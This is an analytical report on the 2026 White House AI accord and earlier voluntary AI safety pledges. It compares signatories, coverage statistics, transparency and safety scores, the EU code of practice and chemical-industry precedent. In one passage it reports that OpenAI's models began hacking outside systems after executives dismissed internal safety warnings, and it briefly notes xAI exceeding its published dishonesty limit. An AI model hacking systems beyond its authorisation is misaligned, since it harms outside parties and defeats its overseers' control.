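Zuckerberg brought his own views on regulation to the drafting. In August he had objected to a proposed national AI regulator during a phone call with Trump, according to a Business Insider report cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The regulator would have resembled FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the President's light-touch approach.

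He probably didn't write the accord only to head off the regulator, because it includes a sentence, though a vague one, about turning its steps into law. The timing does fit that motive, and the accord leaves most of the checking to companies and the auditors they hire. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to".

### Who signed and who was at the lunch

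The table compares the two lists of signatories. Its third column shows whether *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names anyone from each company as a confirmed guest.

| Company | White House commitments | On the guest list | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Signed |
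| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Signed |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | – |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | – |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Yes | Signed |
| Palantir | September 2023 | Yes | – |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | – |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | – |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | – |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | – |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | – |
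| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | – |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | – |
| xAI | Never | Yes | Signed |

Eight of the eleven missing companies had nobody on the guest list for the lunch. That is probably the main reason those eight didn't sign, since Zuckerberg and Huang were collecting support among the guests, but it doesn't explain how the White House chose whom to invite. The heads of AMD, Broadcom, Micron, ServiceNow and Palo Alto Networks were on the list, but none of them signed.

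### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, as Stan reported. Neither company seems to have said publicly why it didn't sign, and it isn't clear whether anyone asked them to.

A quarrel with the administration is unlikely to be the reason. Both companies had signed memorandums supporting the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. A White House official also expected both to attend the March 2026 signing of a non-binding pledge on data centres' electricity costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026).

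Perhaps the drafters did not regard Amazon and Microsoft as frontier developers. Both train their own models, but they also do a lot of business selling access to other companies' models. This explanation fits Amazon better than Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate its models. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia, chiefly a chip designer, signed.

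Who represented Amazon may have mattered, since Isenstadt and Curi listed Bezos as its founder, not its chief executive. But that wouldn't explain Microsoft's case, because Nadella is its chief executive. The short notice could have been a problem for cautious legal departments, though Google's evidently had enough time.

None of these explanations is convincing for both companies. Their leaders were in the room where others were signing, so their absence from the list is somewhat better evidence of a choice than Adobe's or Cohere's, but it is still not evidence that they refused.

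### Apple's second absence

Neither Apple's chairman, Tim Cook, nor its chief executive, John Ternus, was at the lunch, according to BriefTea's *Apple was missing from Trump's White House AI meeting*, a summary of a CNBC report. No one else from Apple was on the guest list. Isenstadt and Curi counted 31 confirmed guests and identified 29 of them. If Trump and Johnson were the other two, no unnamed Apple executive was among the 31.

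The list contains only people who had accepted, so it cannot show whether Apple was invited. There appears to be no public evidence that the White House invited the company, that Apple declined, or that anyone sent it the draft. As in 2023, Apple is missing from a prominent list without an explanation.

Apple wasn't out of favour with the President. Cook had sat at Trump's table at the dinner for Xi five days earlier, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026).

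BriefTea reports an investor's suggestion that Apple was absent because it focuses on consumer AI and does not develop frontier models. That is a good reason for Apple not to sign, since its own models trail the leading ones and it relies partly on Google, which did sign, for more capable AI. But it is a weaker explanation for Apple not attending, because the guests included chip makers, a cybersecurity company and several investors who don't develop frontier models either.

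### Who now counts as a frontier developer

Four of the seven companies in the first cohort signed the accord, but only one of the eight in the second cohort did. Most of those that did not sign sell business software, prepare data or train less prominent models. Adobe and Salesforce, for example, would have had little to do under an accord about frontier models, so the fall from sixteen signatories to six does not necessarily mean that the industry has become less willing to make promises. The shorter list also omits companies such as Palantir, for which several of the 2023 promises made little sense.

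The accord's signatories are not a reliable list of frontier developers. Of the five American developers in CAISI's testing programme by May 2026, only Microsoft did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five. The same administration therefore had two lists of leading developers within five months, which differed by three companies. Nvidia was probably included more because Huang helped organise the accord than because of the models it makes.

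All six signatories are American. Cohere and Stability AI, the two foreign companies on the earlier list, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The accord therefore does not directly address the Chinese open-weight models that had nearly caught up with American ones by the summer.

### The President's part

Biden's officials convened the companies and announced their names. In 2026 an executive wrote the first draft, and President Trump signed the document himself. He said "I signed it as president" and compared the document to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

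xAI's signature might suggest that what matters is a company's relationship with the president in office. Musk's company was absent under Biden and signed under Trump, and at the lunch Musk sat on Trump's left. But xAI was also far more important as a developer by 2026 than it had been in 2023. Both things changed, and the accord can't show which of them mattered.

Good relations with Trump were apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman", a favourite target of Trump's supporters, but he signed. Apple did not sign, although its chairman had just dined with the President.

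The President's role may matter more for how long the accord lasts. A document so closely associated with Trump could be neglected once he leaves office, as the 2023 commitments were after Biden. In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

### Deadlines for December and January

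The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026 they met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
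| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by the end of December, but nobody could say exactly when a company had failed to give "priority" to research on societal risks. The dates are especially useful for checking on xAI, which missed its own deadline for a safety framework in 2025.

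The deadlines are soft. A company has to hire its auditor by 31 December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditor is hired, and they are "internal", so each company may be able to set its own. The board meeting is only a goal. The White House said each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

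On the day of the signing, Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force seems to have taken on at least part of that job. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, also attended the December meeting. The 2023 commitments had no official body to call the signatories back to agree on dates. The task force has no evident power to punish a company that misses a date.

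No company appears to have joined since September. The White House named the same six companies in December, listing xAI as its parent, SpaceX. Zuckerberg may have wanted an accord for the whole industry, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon had joined after two months.

### Supporters and critics

People close to the deal praised it most warmly. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, credited the President's leadership and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety.

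Some outsiders were also fairly positive. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

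Amodei was less enthusiastic about the accord than the other signatories. He had been calling for slower development of frontier models, and he told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, but they may well want different next steps.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. His argument gained some support on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers could help with this kind of failure by giving safety staff a route to the board that did not depend on those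 executives. This would work only if the committee were truly independent and willing to overrule management.

Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. For those steps, the accord adds a president's signature. The board committee and the outside assessment of a company's controls are more likely to be new, and companies have yet to settle most of the details of both.

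Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. Liability and regulation could build on the accord if Congress wrote its steps into law. The accord is a weaker basis for changing the race dynamics, because its four layers require a company to fix the problems it finds but do not appear to require it to hold back a model until it has done so. The Seoul commitments did require this for the most severe risks. Under the accord, a company that fears losing to a rival could release the model first and send the auditor's findings to the board afterwards.

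## How much of the industry the signatures covered

A company has less reason to keep a burdensome promise when its competitors never made it, so the White House commitments depended partly on how much of the industry had signed them. The sixteen signatories account for 44% to 80% of the entries on seven published lists of AI developers or models, depending on the list.

Five of the lists count companies. One is of the original signatories to the Seoul commitments. Two come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers grade AI developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 companies and names the ten that the first edition covered in October 2023. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists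 the six companies in the top tier of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

The other two lists are of models, and both come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The first contains the 33 models, up to mid-2025, that Epoch AI thinks took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of total computation) to train. GPT-4 took about twice that many. The second contains 95 "notable" models from 2025, which Stanford HAI broke down by developer.

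| List | Signatories' share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, October 2023 | 8 of 10 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI | 80% |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, to mid-2025 | 24 of 33 models: OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Inflection 2, Meta 2, Nvidia 1 | 73% |
| Original Seoul list, May 2024 | 9 of 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 56% |
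| Arena's top tier, March 2026 | 3 of 6 companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 50% |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 6 of 13 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI | 46% |
| Notable models, 2025 | At least 43 of 95 models: OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, Meta 3, Nvidia 2 | 45% |
| Safety Index, July 2026 | 4 of 9 companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 44% |

The figure for notable models is a minimum, because Stanford HAI's chart names only the 20 organisations with the most models.

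Coverage has fallen since 2023, though not steadily. Epoch AI's high-compute list has no release dates, but its models can be grouped by the year their developers announced them. All 4 models from 2023 came from signatories, compared with 10 of 17 (59%) in 2024 and 10 of 12 (83%) in the first half of 2025. Coverage dropped in 2024 because Mistral, Zhipu, xAI, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco reached a scale that only signatories had reached the year before. The rebound in 2025 probably doesn't mean much, because it is based on a handful of models and the data stop before xAI released Grok 4.

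These numbers are also uncertain, because Epoch AI had to estimate the computation behind many of the models from their test results, and it found another 22 models that might be over the threshold. Coverage would be 44% (24 of 55 models) if all 22 belonged to companies that hadn't signed, and 84% if they all belonged to signatories.

### Why the lists disagree

A threshold based on computation favours developers with a lot of money and chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have none of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have 4 and 11, respectively, of the notable models from 2025. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it sets a new best result on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations or has over a million monthly users, so efficient models that cost much less to train can qualify. Stanford HAI warns that the set of notable models is hand-picked and not a census.

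Geography explains most of the rest. Signatories made roughly 85% of the 50 American models on the notable list (joint projects make the counts overlap slightly) and probably almost none of the 30 Chinese ones, so the share of a list that they covered depends largely on how many Chinese developers its compilers included. The Transparency Index had no Chinese companies until 2025, when Wan and colleagues added DeepSeek and Alibaba because Chinese models had become much more capable. Adding them accounts for some of the fall from 80% to 46%.

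Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe and Cohere declined to take part, and Stability AI did not respond. All six are signatories, and none received a grade. The paper names only 22 of the 23 companies, and 12 of those 22 (about 55%) had signed.

Mistral has the same weight as OpenAI if coverage is measured by the number of companies. Measuring it by the number of models gives more weight to developers that release often, and OpenAI alone accounts for a fifth of the notable models from 2025.

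Counting users would probably be the most informative measure, because it would show how many people rely on AI from a company that made the promises. Nobody can do this properly, because nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download, and Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Outside China, the signatories' share of users would probably be higher than their share of the companies on any list since 2024, but this is a guess based on how many people use ChatGPT or the products of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

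All of these figures overstate how much AI the commitments covered. The 24 high-compute models from signatories include GPT-4, which OpenAI released before the commitments existed. Many people who use a signatory's product are using one of its smaller, cheaper models, which the September 2023 clause left out.

### American companies that never signed

Besides xAI, several other American organisations on the lists did not sign the commitments. Wan and colleagues graded Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Writer, which sells language models to businesses. The first edition graded Hugging Face, best known for a website where developers share open models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, made one of the notable models of 2025.

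Other American companies that didn't sign, such as Character.AI and Databricks, are not among the graded companies or on the high-compute list. Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Databricks, a data-management company, released an open-weight model called DBRX in March 2024.

Most of these companies resemble ones that did sign. Adobe and Stability AI compete with Midjourney in image generation, and Cohere sells language models to largely the same customers as Writer. It is hard to find a rule that admits the second cohort but excludes these companies, which suggests that contacts in Washington mattered more than what a company built.

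For Midjourney, the most important pledge would have been the fifth, on watermarks and similar markers, because images are its main product. Under the September clause, it would have had to mark the output of each new version stronger than its previous best. That would probably have included Midjourney V7, its flagship model in 2025.

Character.AI would have been more affected by the promise to protect children. Its chatbots invite long personal conversations, and many of its users have been teenagers. But the promise was so vague that the company could have signed without changing its minimum age or what its characters could talk about.

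### Absentees' models on signatories' clouds

Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model through Azure, its cloud service, on 29 January 2025, nine days after the model's release. A business can therefore buy a model from Microsoft, a signatory, even though the model's developer never made the commitments.

The model-specific pledges probably didn't cover this kind of hosting. The July clause applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, which R1 probably wasn't. The September clause doesn't specify who must have made the new model. R1 was probably stronger than any language model Microsoft had built itself, so on a literal reading Microsoft should have red-teamed it and published a report. But the White House almost certainly meant each company's own models. A promise to protect unreleased weights, for example, makes no sense for a model whose weights DeepSeek had already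 published.

Hosts can still do useful work without such a duty. Microsoft, for example, tested Grok 4, which it also sells, and reported the unfavourable results. But Microsoft chose to do this, and another signatory could have offered the model without any warning.

Signatories have an even larger share of the hardware. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. Some absentees depend on them directly. Wan and colleagues list Amazon's and Google's clouds among the computing providers of Writer and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. Measured by hardware, the signatures covered most of the industry, including absentees. But signatories did not promise to check what customers train on their chips or in their data centres, so Nvidia's signature applied only to its own models, not to the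 thousands that other developers trained on its hardware.

### How signatories and absentees score

Coverage matters less if companies behave the same whether or not they signed. The two indexes allow a rough comparison of signatories and non-signatories, although neither was designed to test the White House commitments.

Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model for the Transparency Index. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other inputs behind the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about problems. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent.

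The Safety Index relies more on judgement. Seven experts reviewed public documents, companies' survey answers and other evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. They gave each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute converts these grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

The Transparency Index scores in the table come from the paper, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The Safety Index column shows the plain average of each company's six area grades. These averages are slightly lower than the institute's overall scores, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

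| Company | Signed? | Transparency Index 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | – |
| Writer | No | 72 | – |
| AI21 Labs | No | 66 | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | 2.55 |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 1.95 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 0.23 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 1.05 |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 0.12 |
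| Midjourney | No | 14 | – |
| xAI | No | 14 | 0.45 |
| Z.ai | No | – | 0.57 |
| **Mean, signatories** | | **47.8** | **1.91** |
| **Mean, absentees** | | **34.6** | **0.41** |

(One passage in the paper gives lower figures for Anthropic and Meta, but the scores above reproduce its overall average of 40.69.)

Signatories score higher than absentees on both indexes. On transparency the gap is about 13 points, and IBM accounts for much of it. Without IBM, the signatories' mean drops to 38.4, less than 4 points above the absentees'. But the medians are 40 and 26, so the typical signatory still disclosed more than the typical absentee.

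There are clear exceptions. Writer and AI21 Labs outscored every signatory except IBM, and DeepSeek finished a point ahead of Meta. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship, Llama 4, and that Google released documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned it about its public commitments. Both companies had promised the White House that they would report on their significant new models.

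The gap on safety is much larger, roughly a C against a grade between F and D−. No non-signatory beat a signatory overall in July 2026, but Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− for handling current harms, while Meta got a D−. The previous edition had also ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta then rose to fourth while xAI fell to seventh. Neither company's position on the White House commitments changed in those months, so something else must have changed their rankings.

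The four signatories in the Safety Index are also the four companies that the institute criticised for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. This criticism counts somewhat less against them because most of the non-signatories had no comparable pledge to weaken. Still, a company can evidently score well against its rivals even after weakening or dropping its own pledges.

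### Whether signing made the difference

The gaps are weak evidence about the effect of signing, because the signatories differ from the non-signatories in many other ways. The White House began with the leading American developers, which already had safety researchers, policy staff and a reputation in Washington to protect. All four signatories in the Safety Index came from this first cohort. Four of the five non-signatories are foreign, and the panel graded them partly on published safety frameworks, which are more common among American developers.

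Scores on the Transparency Index depend a good deal on business model. Wan and colleagues classify four companies as selling mainly to other businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a model was made. IBM and Amazon, which signed the commitments, average 67, while Writer and AI21 Labs, which did not, average 69. Among companies that serve both businesses and consumers, signatories average 40.7 and non-signatories 22.5, but three of the four non-signatories are based in China or France.

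Companies that submitted their own reports to the researchers also scored higher, averaging 54 compared with 25 for the others. Five of the six scored signatories submitted a report, compared with two of the seven absentees. Among the companies that submitted one, the absentees averaged 69 and the signatories 48. Willingness to cooperate may be part of why a company signs a pledge, but signing did not create that willingness. Six other signatories refused or ignored the researchers' request and have no scores, and they might have lowered the signatories' average.

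Size is a less convincing explanation than one might expect. Large companies can afford more staff to write policies, and Wan and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum did slightly better than others on questions about how people use their models. They also report averages of 46.4 for established companies and 35.6 for start-ups, but these figures seem to count xAI as a start-up, even though the paper classifies it as established. With xAI counted as established, the final scores average 41.0 for established companies and 40.4 for start-ups. Alibaba is also much larger than Writer or AI21 Labs and disclosed far less.

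The eight companies that had signed all or part of the European Union's code of practice averaged 11.2 points more on the Transparency Index than the five that had not, a gap almost as big as the one for the White House commitments. Yet the EU published the code midway through the grading, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not affected the scores. A pledge can therefore seem to improve companies' behaviour when it has only attracted companies that were already more open. Five of the eight signatories had also signed the White House commitments, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from that earlier pledge.

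A better test would compare each company before and after it signed, but the scores don't go back far enough. The first Transparency Index came out in October 2023, a month after the second group of companies signed, and the first Safety Index followed in November 2024. Even in the early results, signatories had no consistent advantage. Of the two companies in the 2023 index that had not signed, Hugging Face scored well above the average and AI21 Labs well below it.

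AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 without the company signing the White House commitments, while the score of Meta, one of the first signatories, fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. These changes may be partly due to different questions, since 55 of the 100 were new in 2025 and only 9 stayed the same.

The security of model weights allows a more direct comparison, because the companies made a specific promise about it to the White House. Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing that counted towards that promise. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they graded had disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their flagship model's weights. They attribute the improvement to their index, which led some companies to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies overlap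 only partly, and the scoring rules differ. Still, some companies seem to have disclosed information when outside researchers asked for it directly and published scores, after failing to disclose it under the White House promise.

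## Why companies join such pledges or stay out

Meta signed the White House commitments in 2023, refused to sign a European code of practice in 2025 and drafted President Trump's accord in 2026. It clearly had no general position for or against pledges. A company's choice depends on a particular pledge's benefits and burdens, and both vary a lot between companies.

### What a company can gain by joining

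One benefit of signing is a better reputation. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so they may take a signature as a sign that its developer is careful. This should help most just before a launch, when a company has no record to point to. But a signature is weak evidence of care if careless companies can sign just as easily, and the White House commitments had no monitor and no penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of American chemical companies, calls this problem a "smoke screen" because a shared standard makes good and bad companies look alike.

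Companies also have some interest in a pledge that covers their rivals, because an accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them. That risk was part of the reason for the White House lunch in September 2026, which Rugaber and colleagues describe as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

A company may also join to influence later rules. Voluntary promises can become the basis for binding ones, as when Biden's executive order built on the White House commitments. Companies that help write the promises can propose steps they already take. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR in the report carried by Michigan Public that established firms can "game it to benefit them" while newcomers have no say. This incentive is strongest for early signatories and for whoever writes the text.

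Other companies hope to avoid binding rules altogether. If an industry has already made promises, it can argue that a law is premature. Zuckerberg's actions in 2026 fit this motive. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks played a key role in lobbying the President not to sign an order on AI in May. Months later, Zuckerberg objected to the proposed regulator and drafted the accord.

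Signing can also give companies access to government, because it puts their executives in front of officials who buy, test and write rules for AI. In 2023, though, access often came before the signature. Four of the first seven companies to sign had already met Biden in May.

Finally, signing a pledge may require almost no change from a company. FedScoop noted that companies were likely to work on many of the subjects of the White House commitments anyway. Prem Trivedi, a policy director at the think tank New America, told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing commitments". If nobody checks whether companies comply, a company that doesn't already do what it promises can also sign without changing much.

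### From a public promise to a deception case

Signing also carries the risk of a deception case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A case over an AI pledge would go roughly as follows:

1. The company makes a claim to the public, for example by posting the commitments on its website.
2. It does something different. The agency has to identify a promise specific enough to break, such as the one to publish reports on new models.
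3. The agency shows that the claim was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. This test comes from the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.
4. The agency files a complaint. Companies often settle by accepting an order, which can last 20 years.
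5. If the company breaks the order, the agency can seek a fine. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5 alone.

In the closest precedent, a privacy case, Google accepted an order in 2011 that barred it from, among other things, misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. The following year it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's code of conduct. Misrepresenting compliance with a voluntary industry code can therefore become part of a federal case, but the fine depended on the earlier order.

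No AI safety pledge appears to have led to a Section 5 case. The FTC has pursued companies for exaggerating what their AI products can do, but those cases concerned advertising claims. In a case over the White House commitments, materiality might be the hardest part to prove. The FTC would have to show that the promises were likely to affect people's choice of chatbot, and probably few consumers have read them.

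The risk also depends on what a company says about its signature. OpenAI posted the commitments itself, while Apple seems to have left the announcement to the White House. A case against Apple would have to rely on a government fact sheet or a statement Apple made elsewhere, so its silence may have protected it, intentionally or not.

Joining can also reduce legal risk. King and Lenox point out that a company accused of causing harm could cite its participation in a voluntary programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. For a developer worried about lawsuits over its models, this protection might outweigh the small risk of a deception case.

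### Other reasons to stay out

Rivals can learn from public reports on a model how a company built it, and people who want to sue the company can quote them. These risks are greatest for companies that usually keep such details secret.

Pledges also reduce a company's flexibility, mainly because outsiders can see when it changes course. Critics could catch xAI exceeding its limit on dishonesty because xAI had published the limit. This gives companies a reason to promise less or more vaguely.

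A company may stay out of a pledge because it doesn't want to appear beside a particular president, since few large companies can safely side with one party for long. Gold was already describing "strange headwinds" for the industry in Washington three days after Trump's lunch.

A company may also stay out because it can benefit from other companies' restraint. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership, such as the results of lobbying, without joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. The industry shares the benefits of success in the same way. If AI pledges calm the public or delay a law, every developer gains, including those that promised nothing.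 A developer that stays out could also win customers while its rivals spend extra months on testing.

Free riding is worthwhile only if keeping the promise is burdensome. Companies avoided little by staying out of the White House commitments, since they could have signed and then done very little.

### The EU code, where companies gave reasons

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides better evidence about motives, because several companies publicly explained their decisions. The EU published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

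The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Seven of them had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI regarded the EU's AI code of practice as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) says the code is meant to give signatories legal certainty, and reports that Microsoft's president said his company would probably sign.

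xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Under those provisions, signatories need a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Reuters reported that they also have to publish summaries of the content they used to train their models. xAI was therefore willing to make promises about severe risks but objected to rules that affect every model and the data behind it.

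Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went well beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that it could slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies. Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, but it signed the full code after the Commission refused.

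Apple is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and it does not appear to have given a reason. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be listed, so Apple could have signed secretly, but that seems unlikely. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU code by sending in a form, so Apple's absence is somewhat better evidence of a choice than its absence from the White House list in 2023. Apple may have decided that it could comply in its own way. It would probably need only the transparency and copyright chapters, because its models are well behind the most advanced ones.

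The link to binding law changes the calculation. A company that stayed out of the White House commitments took on no duties, while one that refuses the EU code still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes what refusing involves:

| | Companies that sign | Companies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | The same | The same |
| Showing compliance | Follow the code | Report their own measures and explain how these meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code |
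| Official scrutiny | Mainly whether they follow the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
| Changes to the code | The Commission shares updates with them | No equivalent promise |

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories expect smaller fines. They also have their own taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, which gives them regular contact with the regulator. They can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office said it would not necessarily treat early gaps in compliance as breaches.

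A company gains little from free riding in this system, because its rivals' signatures do not reduce its own duties. According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, so "forcing" is an exaggeration, but the pressure is real and probably explains why companies that dislike the law still signed the code.

A desire for flexibility best fits Meta's choices. The company rejected a detailed code written by independent experts and monitored by a regulator. A year later it drafted a one-page accord whose signatories would develop the standards themselves.

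### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have measured the results of similar choices in other industries. In the best-known case, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

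Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. American law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

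Larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to join. These firms lose the most when the industry has a bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the programme's good name to protect them.

Joining did not seem to make firms cleaner faster. In King and Lenox's main comparison, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. Some of their other models showed members improving more slowly relative to their sectors. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so there is only weak evidence that membership did harm, but stronger evidence that it did no measurable good.

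The study's models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone would have made Responsible Care look like a success.

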